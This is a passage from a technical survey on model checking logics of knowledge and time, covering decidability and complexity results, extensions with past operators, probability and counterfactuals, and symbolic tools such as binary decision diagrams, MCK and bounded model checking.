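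Chains can also go backwards, from a tape to one that might have come before it. But because the machine is deterministic, if any chain connects a tape to a halted one, the machine gets from the first to the second by running forwards.

Let $\mathit{start}$ be true at the end marker if the history describes the machine's starting tape, and $\mathit{halted}$ if the history shows the machine in a halting state. Neither agent observes these facts. The formula

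$$G(\mathit{start} \rightarrow C_G \neg\mathit{halted})$$

is then true exactly when the machine never halts. All the histories in a chain have the same length, so a chain can only follow a computation that fits on a tape of that length. But $G$ covers starting tapes of every length. An algorithm that could check this formula for every model would also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

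The first study of model checking for knowledge and time proved this undecidability result for linear time in 1999, and Shilov and Garanina proved it for CTL with common knowledge. With a single agent, common knowledge is the same as knowledge, so the problem stays decidable.

### Leaving out "until"

The 1999 study also found that model checking linear time with common knowledge under spr is PSPACE-complete if the language lacks "until". Removing $U$ also removes $F$ and $G$, which are defined from it, and leaves $X$ as the only temporal operator. A formula with $d$ nested $X$ operators can refer to at most $d$ steps ahead. Under spr, all histories in a chain of indistinguishable histories have the same length, so only histories of at most $d$ steps matter.

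There can be exponentially many of these histories, but storing one takes only polynomial memory. To refute $C_G\,p$, the algorithm must find a chain from the current history to one where $p$ is false. The chain may be exponentially long, but the algorithm can find it by repeated halving, as it finds long paths under the clock view. Shilov and Garanina use this method for a related branching-time language with actions.

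The problem is PSPACE-hard because the Turing machine construction still works for a tape of fixed length. If $X^m$ stands for $m$ nested $X$ operators, then

$$X^m(\mathit{start} \rightarrow C_G \neg\mathit{halted})$$

means that the machine does not halt using only $m$ cells of tape. By choosing $m$ polynomial in the size of the machine's input, we can translate any problem in PSPACE into a formula of this form.

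So an algorithm can check whether a fact is common knowledge after exactly ten steps, but no algorithm can check for every model whether it is common knowledge at all times. The decidability of the first problem also depends on synchrony. Under asynchronous perfect recall (apr), a chain can lead to ever longer histories, so limiting the temporal operators does not limit the tape. Shilov and Garanina cite an earlier proof that common knowledge makes model checking undecidable under apr even without temporal operators.

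### Agents that do not learn

In the tiling and Turing machine constructions, agents keep receiving information they could not have predicted. The definition of no learning carries over to finite models, with histories in place of points, so an agent that cannot tell two histories apart now will not be able to later. Under spr, two histories are indistinguishable to such an agent exactly when they have the same length and their first states look the same to it.

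In the lamp example, agent 1 learns at time 1, when the lamp either turns red or stays dark. If the model instead begins one step later, with $a_1$ and $b_1$ as its initial states, agent 1 sees a red or a dark lamp at time 0 and a green one afterwards, so it does not learn. Agent 2 does not learn either, because it never sees any difference between the two runs. If we put $s_0$ back as the single initial state, agent 1 learns again. The usual conversion to a model with one initial state therefore does not preserve the property that agents do not learn, and *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* allows several initial states.

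If no agent learns, model checking under spr is in PSPACE for all three languages, even with common knowledge. The algorithm only has to store, for each initial state $s$, the set of states that the system can reach from $s$ in the time that has passed. These sets depend only on the time, so they are the same for all histories that an agent cannot tell apart. An agent's information set is the union of the sets for all initial states that it cannot tell from the actual one, so the algorithm does not have to repeat the powerset construction for nested knowledge.

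In the shortened lamp model at time 1, the set for $a_1$ is $\{a_2\}$ and the set for $b_1$ is $\{b_2\}$. On the run from $a_1$, agent 1 has the information set $\{a_2\}$ and knows $p$, while agent 2 has $\{a_2, b_2\}$. To evaluate $K_2 K_1 p$, we also consider the run from $b_1$. Agent 1 has the set $\{b_2\}$ on that run and does not know $p$, so $K_2 K_1 p$ is false. The same sets suffice for any depth of nesting. For common knowledge, we follow chains of indistinguishable initial states, and there are only finitely many initial states. The algorithm stores the initial state, the current state and at most $|S|$ sets of states, which takes polynomial memory.

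This result has limited practical use because it excludes any agent that receives a message or reading it could not have predicted. It is useful mainly for showing that perfect recall makes model checking computationally demanding only when agents also receive new information.

Assuming that agents do not learn does not improve the known complexity bounds for the memoryless views. Huang and van der Meyden proved hardness for CTLK under the clock view (clk) using models made of separate cycles, in which the agents already do not learn. A variant with a single agent that observes nothing gives the same lower bound under spr, because such an agent can remember only how many steps have passed.

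Under apr, the complexity without learning is still open. Here, two histories look the same to an agent that does not learn exactly when their first states look the same to it and its observation has changed the same number of times in both. But different agents may have seen different numbers of changes. Suppose that agent 2 sees a light change colour at every step, while agent 1 observes nothing. Neither learns, but agent 1 cannot rule out any number of changes for agent 2. The agents no longer share a clock that determines one family of sets for everyone, so an algorithm may again need nested information. With common knowledge, even decidability is open. The decidability of satisfiability without learning does differ between the two kinds of perfect recall, since the problem is decidable but non-elementary under spr and undecidable under apr.

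### Summary of the complexity results

The table gives the complexity of model checking when the input lists the model's states one by one. The number $k \geq 1$ is the formula's alternation depth, and "PH-hard" means hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy.

| View | Common knowledge | CTLK | LTLK | CTL\*K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obs | with or without | PTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
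| clk | with or without | PH-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| spr, apr | without | $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE-complete | $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE-complete | $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE-complete |
| spr, apr | with | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| spr, no learning | with or without | PH-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| apr, no learning | without | PH-hard, in $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE |
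| apr, no learning | with | decidability open | decidability open | decidability open |

In the table, the row depends on what the agents remember and whether the formula contains $C_G$, and the column depends on the formula's temporal operators. For example, $G(p \rightarrow K_2 K_1 p)$ is an LTLK formula of depth 2. Checking such formulas is in PSPACE under obs and clk, and in EXPSPACE under spr and apr.

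Each entry describes the hardest inputs of its kind, so a particular input may be easier. For example, the lockstep search checks this formula under spr with far less than exponential memory. Similarly, "undecidable" means that no algorithm works for all models and formulas, but we can still work out by hand what is common knowledge in the lamp example.

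## Adding past time, deadlines, fixpoints, probability and counterfactuals

The language so far has operators for the future, knowledge and common knowledge. It cannot express that an agent must learn of a fault within ten steps, that the agent considers a fault unlikely, or that it knows what would have prevented one. Further operators can express all of this, but each breaks some step of the algorithms. Agents here have synchronous perfect recall (spr) unless stated otherwise.

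### Past time

Past operators mirror the future ones:

- $Y\varphi$ ("yesterday"): $\varphi$ was true one step earlier.
- $\mathit{Once}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true now or was true at some earlier time.
- $\varphi\,S\,\psi$ ("since"): $\psi$ is true now or was true at some earlier time, and $\varphi$ has been true ever since.

With past operators, the lamp machine needs just one green state $g$ instead of $a_2$ and $b_2$. In the version with the silent fault, we add a fact $f$ that is true only at the moment of a fault, in $a_1$ (red lamp) and $d_1$ (dark lamp). Then $\mathit{Once}\,f$ means "a fault has occurred".

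This simplification breaks the powerset construction, even for formulas of alternation depth 1. At time 2 agent 1's information set is $\{g\}$ on every run, but the agent knows $\mathit{Once}\,f$ if the lamp was red and not if it was dark. The construction can evaluate $K_i\psi$ only if the truth of $\psi$ is determined by what happens from the current state on, and the truth of $\mathit{Once}\,f$ depends on how the system reached that state.

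Bollig and colleagues solve this by running an automaton alongside the model to keep track of the temporal formula. For $\mathit{Once}\,f$ the automaton needs two states, "seen" and "unseen". The algorithm stores the pairs of a model state and an automaton state that are compatible with the agent's observations, instead of an information set. Bollig and colleagues call this record an observer.

| History | Information set | Pairs in the observer |
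|---|---|---|
| $s_0\,a_1\,g$ | $\{g\}$ | $(g, \text{seen})$ |
| $s_0\,d_1\,g$ | $\{g\}$ | $(g, \text{seen})$, $(g, \text{unseen})$ |
| $s_0\,b_1\,g$ | $\{g\}$ | $(g, \text{seen})$, $(g, \text{unseen})$ |

If $\psi$ also refers to the future, the automaton has to guess what will happen, so some pairs contain wrong guesses. To evaluate $K_i\psi$, the algorithm therefore looks for a pair that makes $\psi$ false now and has a continuation that confirms its guesses. The agent knows $\psi$ if there is no such pair.

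The automaton can have exponentially many states in the length of the formula. A set of pairs takes one bit for each possible pair, so storing it can take exponential space, whereas an information set takes only $|S|$ bits. At depth 1, past operators therefore raise the complexity of model checking from PSPACE-complete to EXPSPACE-complete. The exponential growth is only in the length of the formula. For a fixed formula, the automaton has a fixed size, so the memory is still polynomial in the size of the model.

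The lower bound already holds for one agent, one knowledge operator and no deadlines. As in the earlier hardness proof for perfect recall, a run lists the cells of a tiling with their column numbers, here in rows of $2^m$ cells. The model also places two marks on cells, and the agent sees everything except these marks. After the last row, the agent considers every placement of the marks possible, so

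$$K_a(\mathit{pair} \rightarrow \mathit{good})$$

checks all vertical neighbours at once. Here $\mathit{pair}$ means that the second mark is on the first cell after the first mark with the same column number, and $\mathit{good}$ means that the colours of the two cells match. The formula must apply to the end of the grid, because earlier the agent would also consider other grids possible. From there, only past operators can refer back to the marks. The earlier proof had no past operators and needed a second agent to compare column numbers.

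The upper bound covers formulas that nest knowledge operators of the same agent. The truth value of $K_a\xi$ is the same after all histories that agent $a$ cannot tell apart, so an inner observer can supply it as a new fact. This fails for $K_b\xi$ inside $K_a$, because agent $b$ may have seen different things in those histories. Bollig and colleagues leave the complexity at greater alternation depths open.

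### Deadlines

A logic can express a deadline by adding an interval to a temporal operator. In Bollig and colleagues' logic, $F_{[3,5]}\,\text{alarm}$ means that the first alarm comes between three and five steps from now. An alarm after one step makes the formula false, even if there is another after four.

Only the first occurrence matters, so the automaton needs just one counter for each operator with a deadline. A deadline of a million steps takes about 20 bits, whereas writing it with nested $X$ operators would take a million symbols. The problem therefore stays in EXPSPACE with deadlines of this kind.

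Under the more common reading, any alarm within the interval counts. The automaton may then have to track many separate occurrences, and model checking is EXPSPACE-complete even without knowledge or past operators. Bollig and colleagues conjecture that model checking becomes 2-EXPSPACE-complete when both are added at alternation depth 1. All these results assume that time advances in steps. If time is continuous, even checking whether an observer can discover a secret is undecidable.

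### Formulas about the past only

If a formula has no future operators, a finite history determines whether it is true, so a finite history is enough to show that a requirement is violated. For each subformula, Cohen and Lomuscio therefore build an automaton that accepts the histories after which the subformula is true.

To build an automaton for "agent $a$ considers $\varphi$ possible", we start with such an automaton for $\varphi$. Wherever the old automaton can read a state $s$, we let the new one also read every state that looks the same to agent $a$. The new automaton then accepts a history exactly when the old one accepts some history that the agent cannot distinguish from it. We also intersect the new automaton with the model to exclude sequences that the system cannot produce, which multiplies its size by at most $|S|$.

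Negation is the step that takes the most computation. To negate "agent $a$ considers $\varphi$ possible", we must first make the automaton deterministic, which can make it exponentially larger.

A positive specification contains knowledge operators but has negation only in front of atomic facts. To check it, the algorithm searches for histories that satisfy its negation, in which every "knows" has become "considers possible". No subset construction is necessary, and the running time is at most

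$$|S|^{2|\varphi|}.$$

For a fixed formula, this is polynomial in $|S|$ at any nesting depth. A specification that contains only "considers possible" needs one subset construction, so checking it takes time exponential in the size of the model. In general, the height of the tower of exponentials depends on how often negation is applied to a formula with an exposed "considers possible", not on how often the agents alternate.

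In Cohen and Lomuscio's example, a sender transmits a bit over a channel that delivers it either immediately or one step late. If the receiver has held the bit for $n$ steps, then the receiver knows that the sender knows that the receiver knows, and so on through $n$ rounds, that the receiver has it. This specification contains $2n$ nested knowledge operators, and earlier algorithms needed a tower of exponentials of height $2n$. The new bound is $|S|^{6(n+1)}$, which is polynomial in the number of states for fixed $n$ but still very large. With $n = 1$ and a thousand states, it is $10^{36}$.

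The EXPSPACE lower bound does not contradict this result. The formula in that proof requires that no run encodes a correct tiling, so its knowledge operator is under a negation. The formula also uses future operators.

### Fixpoints

The mu-calculus has variables that stand for sets of points. The formula $\nu Z.\psi$ denotes the largest set $Z$ that equals the set of points where $\psi$ is true, and $\mu Z.\psi$ denotes the smallest. (Every $Z$ in $\psi$ must be under an even number of negations, which guarantees that these sets exist.) Temporal operators become special cases:

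$$AG\,p = \nu Z.(p \wedge AX\,Z), \qquad EF\,p = \mu Z.(p \vee EX\,Z).$$

The language can also express properties that CTL\* cannot, such as $\nu Z.(p \wedge AX\,AX\,Z)$, which means that $p$ is true now and after every even number of steps.

Adding knowledge operators makes the language expressive enough to define common knowledge:

$$C_{\{a,b\}}\,\varphi = \nu Z.(\varphi \wedge K_a Z \wedge K_b Z).$$

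Model checking is therefore undecidable for two or more agents with synchronous perfect recall, as Shilov and Garanina point out. It remains decidable for agents without memory.

Seeing where the usual method fails helps in finding a decidable part of the language. To evaluate $K_a\psi$, the powerset method labels the states where $\psi$ is true, then splits the states by agent $a$'s information sets. It cannot label the states first for $K_a Z$, because $Z$ is unknown until the fixpoint computation ends, and that computation has to evaluate $K_a Z$. All the splitting must therefore happen before the computation begins.

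*Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics* (Bozianu, Dima and Enea, 2013) shows when this is possible. If two agents' knowledge operators both apply to parts of a formula that share an unfinished fixpoint, one agent must observe everything the other observes. The algorithm splits the states first for the better-informed agent and then for the other. The second split doesn't undo the first, because the better-informed agent can work out the other's information set. If each agent sees something the other does not, a split for one can undo the split for the other.

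The condition excludes common knowledge in exactly the cases where it is difficult. It allows the formula for common knowledge in the lamp example, where common knowledge is the same as what agent 2 knows.

All of CTLK is in the decidable fragment, because its knowledge operators never apply to unfinished fixpoints. The fragment can also describe strategies for an agent with limited information. If $[\alpha,\beta]$ means "after agent $a$ does $\alpha$ and the others do $\beta$", then

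$$\nu Z. \bigvee_{\alpha} K_a\Big(p \wedge \bigwedge_{\beta} [\alpha,\beta]\, Z\Big)$$

means that agent $a$ can keep $p$ true forever by actions that it knows to be safe. Reaching a goal is harder to express, because the agent may realise only later that it had already reached the goal. Bozianu and colleagues handle this case by adding a fact to the model that records whether the goal was reached. Model checking the fragment is non-elementary, as it already is for CTLK.

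### Probability

After agent 1 sees a dark lamp, it cannot rule out a silent fault, but it may have good reason to consider one unlikely. To express this, we replace the model's initial states and transitions with probabilities. The result is a partially observed Markov chain, in which each state $s$ has a probability of being initial and each transition from $s$ to $t$ has a probability. The agents keep their observation functions. The probability of a finite history is the product of its initial state's probability and the probabilities of its transitions. These products determine a probability measure $\mu$ on the infinite runs.

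An agent's probability for $\varphi$ at a point is the conditional probability of $\varphi$ given its local state:

$$\Pr{}_i(\varphi) = \frac{\mu(\text{runs } r' \text{ with } (r',m) \sim_i (r,m) \text{ and } \varphi \text{ true at } (r',m))}{\mu(\text{runs } r' \text{ with } (r',m) \sim_i (r,m))}.$$

van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, use this definition for the clock view and for synchronous perfect recall. If an agent does not know the time, it is unclear how to assign probabilities to different moments of the same run.

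Suppose the lamp machine has a visible fault with probability 0.1, a silent fault with probability 0.1, and no fault with probability 0.8. If the lamp is dark at time 1, agent 1 assigns a fault probability $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$ under both views. At time 2 this probability is still $1/9$ under spr, but it is $1/5$ under clk because the agent has forgotten that the lamp was dark.

An agent can assign probability 1 to a formula without knowing it. Suppose the machine waits in $s_0$ with probability $1/2$ at each step. The run on which it waits forever has probability 0, so agent 1 initially assigns probability 1 to $Fq$ (the machine eventually starts). But the agent does not know $Fq$, because that run is still possible. Knowledge and probability 1 agree for CTLK formulas, whose truth depends only on the history so far.

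With perfect recall, even a very simple question is undecidable for a single agent:

$$EF(\Pr{}_i(p) > c).$$

One probabilistic question is whether the agent can ever assign $p$ a probability above $c$. An information set is not enough to answer this, because the algorithm also needs the probability of each state. There are finitely many sets of states but infinitely many probability distributions over states, so the powerset model becomes infinite.

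The undecidability proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which read a word and change state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter read. No algorithm can decide whether such an automaton accepts some word with probability above $c$. Van der Meyden and Patra build a Markov chain that chooses the letters at random and runs the automaton on them. The agent sees the letters but not the automaton's state. After it sees a word, the probability it assigns to the automaton being in an accepting state equals the probability that the automaton accepts that word.

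Under the clock view, $AF(\Pr_i(p) = c)$ can encode the Skolem problem even for an agent that observes nothing. The Skolem problem asks whether a sequence ever reaches 0 when each term is a fixed linear combination of the previous $k$ terms. When van der Meyden and Patra wrote in 2015, it had been open since the 1930s. In 2006, Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko had avoided it by excluding a set of thresholds $c$ that can be made as small as desired. For the remaining thresholds, they showed the decidability of a logic that can name times explicitly, as in $\exists t\,(\Pr(p(t)) > c)$.

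van der Meyden and Patra prove that two extensions make this logic definitely undecidable:

- **Quantifying over sets of times inside a probability.** Such sets can encode at which times an agent made each observation. Together with linear combinations of probabilities, they can therefore express perfect recall, and the previous undecidability result applies.
- **Polynomials in probabilities at different times.** This is undecidable even for one fixed Markov chain with four states.

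The four-state chain encodes Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in the natural numbers. No algorithm can decide this. In the chain, suitable linear combinations of the state probabilities at time $t$ give

$$x(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^t \quad\text{and}\quad w(t) = t\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^t.$$

To ask whether $n^2 - 2m^2 - 1 = 0$ has a solution, for example, we ask whether there are times $n$ and $m$ with

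$$w(n)^2 x(m)^2 - 2\,x(n)^2 w(m)^2 - x(n)^2 x(m)^2 = 0.$$

The left-hand side equals $n^2 - 2m^2 - 1$ multiplied by $(1/2)^{2n+2m}$, which is never 0.

Such polynomials arise when comparing two conditional probabilities, because these are quotients and clearing the denominators produces products. All these undecidability results depend on temporal operators that can refer to arbitrarily distant times. If a formula refers only to a fixed number of steps ahead, an algorithm can compute the probabilities of the finitely many histories involved.

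### Counterfactuals

An agent may know that something went wrong without knowing what would have prevented it. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, add counterfactuals to LTLK with past operators. In their logic, $\varphi \mathrel{\Diamond\!\!\rightarrow}_a \psi$ means "if $\varphi$ had been true, $\psi$ might have been true". Roughly, it holds if $\psi$ is true on one of the runs that make $\varphi$ true and otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual run. Each agent has its own similarity measure, defined by a temporal formula that compares three runs.

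A closest run may not exist. Suppose $p$ is always true, and we ask what would have happened if $p$ had been true only finitely often. A run on which $p$ stops being true after a thousand steps is closer than one on which it stops after ten, and for any such run, another on which $p$ stops later is closer still. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore follow David Lewis's definition, which does not require a closest run. They also add a variant for cases where some runs cannot be compared for closeness, for instance because each changes a different fact.

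Their main example is a hiring system. In each round, an applicant and a recruiter simultaneously choose a job field and a gender, and the applicant gets an offer if the choices match. The requirement is

$$G\Big(\neg\text{offer} \rightarrow \bigvee_{\alpha,\beta} K_a\big((\alpha \wedge \beta) \mathrel{\Diamond\!\!\rightarrow}_a \text{offer}\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ range over the applicant's attributes. A rejected applicant must know of particular attributes that would have led to an offer. If the applicant sees the recruiter's choice afterwards, the requirement holds. If the choice stays hidden, it fails, because for any attributes the applicant can name, the recruiter may have wanted others. The applicant then knows only that some other application would have succeeded. A weaker version of the requirement, with the disjunction inside $K_a$, demands no more than this.

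Information sets cannot handle counterfactuals. The runs to consider may contradict what the agent has observed, and their similarity to the actual run depends on the whole past and future. Finkbeiner and Siber instead translate the formula into a first-order logic whose variables stand for points. Besides the atomic facts, this logic has a relation $x < y$ for "$x$ is earlier than $y$ on the same run" and a relation $E(x,y)$ for "$x$ and $y$ are at the same time, possibly on different runs". At a point $x$, $K_i\varphi$ becomes

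$$\forall y\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge \mathit{same}_i(x,y) \rightarrow \varphi(y)\big),$$

where $\mathit{same}_i(x,y)$ means that the facts visible to agent $i$ have agreed on the two runs at every time so far. Counterfactuals become longer formulas of the same kind, with quantifiers over the runs to compare.

Model checking is decidable for this first-order logic, and therefore for the combined logic too. The method has non-elementary complexity, a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of nested knowledge operators and counterfactuals. The exact complexity of the problem is unknown. The useful requirements contain only a few nested operators, but Finkbeiner and Siber had not yet built a tool to check them.

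### Logics that compare runs

A knowledge formula such as $G(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$ is a condition on several runs together, and the translation makes this explicit. Security researchers call such conditions hyperproperties.

A formula of HyperLTL, the best-known logic for them, begins with quantifiers over named runs, followed by an ordinary LTL formula. The operator $K_i$ also quantifies over runs, but only those that match the agent's observations so far, and it can do so anew at every moment. As Finkbeiner and Siber report, Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat showed that neither HyperLTL nor LTLK under spr can express everything the other can. For instance, only HyperLTL can require that there are two runs that differ on $p$ at some moment and agree on $p$ forever after, because LTLK cannot compare the same two runs at an unlimited number of times. The first-order logic with $<$ and $E$ can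 express everything that HyperLTL or LTLK can.

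## Symbolic algorithms and software tools

Users usually write their model as a program. A program with $n$ Boolean variables has up to $2^n$ states, so a tool cannot label the states of a large program one by one. Practical tools instead use logical formulas that describe whole sets of states.

### The complexity of checking programs

When the model is a program, CTLK model checking under the observational view (obs) is PSPACE-complete, as mentioned earlier. Lomuscio and Raimondi prove this for systems in which several programs run in parallel and each agent observes the state of its own program. A global state is a list with one entry for each program. Storing one such list takes little memory, even though there are exponentially many of them. The algorithm searches for a reachable state where the formula is false, and keeps only a few global states in memory at a time:

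- To refute $K_i\psi$, it guesses a reachable state in which agent $i$'s program is in the same state as now, and checks that $\psi$ is false there.
- To confirm $EG\,\psi$, it guesses a path step by step, checks $\psi$ at each state and counts the steps. Once the count exceeds the number of global states, the path must have visited some state twice, so it contains a loop.
- To test whether a state is reachable, it uses the method of repeated halving described earlier for the clock view.

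The result applies to the tools MCMAS and VerICS because their input languages translate into such programs and back. Neither tool uses this algorithm, and both can take exponential time in the worst case.

For perfect recall, we can get an upper bound by first expanding the program into an explicit model. This adds one exponential, so model checking formulas of alternation depth $k$ is in $k$-EXPSPACE instead of $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE.

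He and colleagues studied programs using a richer language, which can express what agents know and what they can achieve by choosing strategies. A strategy selects an action based on the agent's current observation. Model checking this language is PSPACE-complete for explicit models. For programs, it is complete for AEXP(poly), the class of problems solvable in exponential time with polynomially many switches between "there is" and "for every". Knowledge operators do not cause the increase, since the lower bound holds without them. A state that an agent considers possible can be written in polynomially many bits, but a strategy must specify an action for each of exponentially many observations.

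What agents know does affect the complexity of model checking for a simpler language about what a group can achieve in one step. Model checking is PSPACE-complete if the group's strategy only has to work in the actual state, but $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NEXP}}$-complete if the same strategy must work in every state that some member considers possible. $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NEXP}}$ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine for problems whose solutions can be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time.

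### Binary decision diagrams

A set of states is a Boolean function of the program's variables, which is true for the states in the set. The lamp machine has the variables $p$ (a fault has occurred), $q$ (the machine has started) and $g$ (the lamp is green). Its five reachable states are those that satisfy

$$Z = q \vee (\neg p \wedge \neg g).$$

We could represent this function by a decision tree that asks for the value of one variable at each level. With three variables, the tree has seven questions and eight answers. A binary decision diagram is what remains after we merge identical subtrees and delete every question whose outcome makes no difference. For $Z$, three questions are left:

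1. Is $q$ true? If so, the state is reachable.
2. If not, is $p$ true? If so, the state is unreachable.
3. If not, is $g$ true? The state is reachable exactly when the answer is no.

For a fixed order of the variables, each Boolean function has only one reduced ordered binary decision diagram. A program can therefore detect that a fixpoint computation has finished by checking that the diagram has stopped changing. It can also apply "and", "or" and "not" directly to diagrams, rename variables, and compute $\exists v\,f$, which is true if $f$ is true for at least one value of $v$.

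Relations between states need a second, primed copy of the variables. The transition relation of the lamp machine is the formula given earlier, $q' \wedge (q \rightarrow (p' \leftrightarrow p)) \wedge (g' \leftrightarrow q)$. Agent 1 observes whether the lamp is green and whether it is red, so two states look the same to it if

$$\mathit{same}_1 = (g \leftrightarrow g') \wedge \big((p \wedge \neg g) \leftrightarrow (p' \wedge \neg g')\big).$$

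To find the reachable states, the algorithm starts with the formula for the initial state, $\neg p \wedge \neg q \wedge \neg g$, and repeatedly adds all successors. The first step adds $q \wedge \neg g$, the second adds $q \wedge g$, and the third adds nothing, so the union is $Z$.

For knowledge, write $Z'$ and $\psi'$ for the formulas $Z$ and $\psi$ with primed variables, and $V'$ for all the primed variables. Then

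$$K_i\psi = \neg\exists V'\,(\mathit{same}_i \wedge Z' \wedge \neg\psi').$$

With fairness conditions, $Z$ must contain only reachable, fair states. The calculation has the same form as for the temporal operator $AX$, with $\mathit{same}_i$ in place of the transition relation. The only reachable state where $q$ is false is the initial one, where the lamp is dark. To compute $K_1 q$, the algorithm therefore removes all states with a dark lamp, which leaves $p \vee g$. So agent 1 knows that the machine has started exactly when the lamp is red or green, and the algorithm finds this without listing any states.

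The method works well only if the diagrams stay small, which often depends on the order of the variables. Suppose an agent observes 20 bits, so $\mathit{same}_i$ compares 20 variables with their primed copies. If each variable is next to its copy in the order, the diagram has 60 decision nodes. If all the copies come after all the originals, it has more than three million, because it must record all 20 original values before comparing the first pair. For some functions, such as integer multiplication, the diagram grows exponentially under every order.

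### Replacing knowledge by a local proposition

The formula $p \vee g$ is a local proposition for agent 1 because its truth depends only on what the agent observes. In 2002, before dedicated tools existed, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge proposed that users find such formulas by hand and then use an ordinary temporal model checker, such as the LTL checker SPIN. *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) lists this among the early approaches.

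To replace $K_1 q$ by $p \vee g$, the user first checks $G((p \vee g) \rightarrow q)$. If this holds, agent 1 knows $q$ whenever $p \vee g$ is true, because every reachable state that looks the same to the agent also satisfies $p \vee g$ and therefore $q$. The user must also show that the agent does not know $q$ when the lamp is dark, the only other case here. One reachable state with a dark lamp and $q$ false is enough. If an agent has many possible observations, the user may need many such checks, and must first guess the right formula. Decision diagrams made this work unnecessary by computing the local proposition.

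A later translation also uses a temporal model checker but needs no guesswork. It treats "looks the same to agent $i$" as another kind of transition and labels each transition with its kind. The formula $K_i \varphi$ then becomes "$\varphi$ holds after every transition of kind $i$ that leads to a reachable state". To test reachability, the translation adds the reverse of every ordinary transition, so the checker can search for a path back to an initial state. Busard and Pecheur (2012), in *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking*, use this translation with an extension of the model checker NuSMV.

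### Perfect recall over a fixed number of steps

The model checker MCK has several algorithms for agents with memory, and each algorithm handles a restricted set of formulas. Huang and van der Meyden describe the algorithms in version 0.5.0, released in November 2010.

The simplest algorithm for synchronous perfect recall (spr) checks what a single agent knows after exactly $d$ steps. The formula has the form $X^d\varphi$, where $\varphi$ contains knowledge operators of agent $i$ and no temporal operators. The algorithm builds a Boolean function $P(o_0 \dots o_d, s)$, which is true if the system can reach state $s$ while the agent observes $o_0, \dots, o_d$. It does this one step at a time:

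$$P(o_0 \dots o_{m+1}, s) = \exists t\,\big(P(o_0 \dots o_m, t) \wedge t \rightarrow s \wedge O_i(s) = o_{m+1}\big).$$

After the observations $o_0 \dots o_d$, the agent knows $\psi$ if $\psi$ is true in every state $t$ for which $P(o_0 \dots o_d, t)$ holds. In the lamp example with $d = 2$, the sequence dark, red, green leads only to $a_2$, and dark, dark, green leads only to $b_2$. The formula $X^2(K_1 p \vee K_1 \neg p)$ is therefore true.

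This function keeps all the agent's observations but only the last state. With several agents that is not enough, because what another agent knows depends on what that agent has observed. MCK then uses functions of entire run prefixes. If $X$ operators are nested at most $d$ deep, a prefix $t$ consists of $d+1$ states, and the function $f^x_\varphi(t)$ is true if $\varphi$ holds at time $x$ of $t$. For $K_i\psi$, $\psi$ must hold at time $x$ of every prefix that agent $i$ cannot tell from $t$ up to that time. For $A\psi$, where $A$ is the path quantifier, $\psi$ must hold at time $x$ of every prefix with the same states as $t$ up to that time. Formulas may contain common knowledge, computed as a fixpoint, but not $F$, $G$ or $U$.

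Keeping whole prefixes takes many more variables. If the program has 30 Boolean variables, the agent observes five of them, and $d$ is 10, the function for one agent has $11 \cdot 5 + 30 = 85$ variables, whereas a function of run prefixes has $11 \cdot 30 = 330$.

For requirements of the form $G\varphi$, where $\varphi$ again contains knowledge operators for only one agent, MCK generates all the information sets the agent can have and checks $\varphi$ in each. It stores each set as a decision diagram but lists the sets individually. The list can have up to $2^{|S|}$ entries, so Huang and van der Meyden consider the algorithm impractical for models with many information sets.

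Under asynchronous perfect recall (apr), "after $d$ steps" is not very useful because the agent may not notice the steps. MCK therefore has an operator $X_i$, which refers to the period after agent $i$'s observation next changes. The formula $X_i\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ holds throughout that period, or if the observation never changes again. Since a period can last any number of steps, the algorithm needs a fixpoint computation to find all the states the system can reach during it.

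### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks for short counterexamples. It encodes the existence of a counterexample of length $k$ as a propositional formula and passes this to a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that satisfy the formula. If there are none, the model checker increases $k$ and tries again.

To refute $G(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$ in the lamp model under obs, we need a state where $p$ is true and agent 1 considers $\neg p$ possible. The propositional formula describes two paths of length $k$. Each must start in the initial state and follow the transition relation. Some state on the first path must satisfy $p$, and some state on the second must satisfy $\neg p$ and look the same to agent 1. There is no solution for $k = 1$, because the lamp is red in the only state where $p$ is true. For $k = 2$, the paths $s_0 a_1 a_2$ and $s_0 b_1 b_2$ are a solution.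 They contain six states with three variables each, so the solver has to find 18 truth values.

The second path starts in the initial state, so the agent considers only reachable states possible. Each further temporal or knowledge operator in a nested formula may require more paths. Some counterexamples, such as those to $F K_1 p$, must continue forever, so they also need a path that ends in a loop.

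A search that finds no counterexample up to length $k$ does not rule out longer ones. To prove a requirement this way, the search must reach a length known to be sufficient, which can be as large as the number of states. The method also applies only to requirements whose negation requires certain paths to exist, with "considers possible" as its only epistemic operator. It can therefore refute $G(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$ but not the secrecy requirement $G\neg K_1 p$, because finding a violation of secrecy would require checking that $p$ is true in all the states that look the same to the agent.

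Unbounded model checking removes this restriction. It uses a SAT solver to build a propositional formula for the set of all states where a requirement holds. The solver finds an assignment for which the requirement fails, the algorithm adds a clause that excludes this assignment and similar ones, and these steps repeat until no failing assignments remain. Lomuscio and Penczek describe this method for all of CTLK, including some past operators.

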